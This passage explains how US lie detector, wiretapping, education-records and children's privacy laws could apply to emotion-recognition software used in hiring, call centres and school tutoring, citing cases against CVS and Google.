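Older laws about lie detectors are also relevant. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff, and it counts voice stress analysers as lie detectors. The law covers devices used to judge honesty, so it probably doesn't cover software that only scores irritation. Massachusetts has its own lie detector law, and in 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant pursue a claim under it against the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews that software had analysed.

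Callers can sometimes rely on wiretapping laws. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording, and also restricts outsiders from listening in. In February 2025 a federal judge there let a lawsuit proceed against Google over software that monitored companies' customer-service calls. At that stage, the judge considered it enough that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes. The case was not about emotion recognition, but a supplier that keeps recordings of callers' voices to improve its detector could face the same argument.

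In schools, the main federal protection concerns records. Parents, and students once they turn 18, can inspect the education records that a school or its contractor keeps and ask for corrections. A tutoring program's estimates of a named student's frustration could well be education records if the program stores them on the school's behalf. The right to correct records was designed for factual mistakes, however, so a family disputing a boredom score would have to show that the student was not bored. Federal law also requires online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from children under 13, although schools have often consented on parents' behalf.
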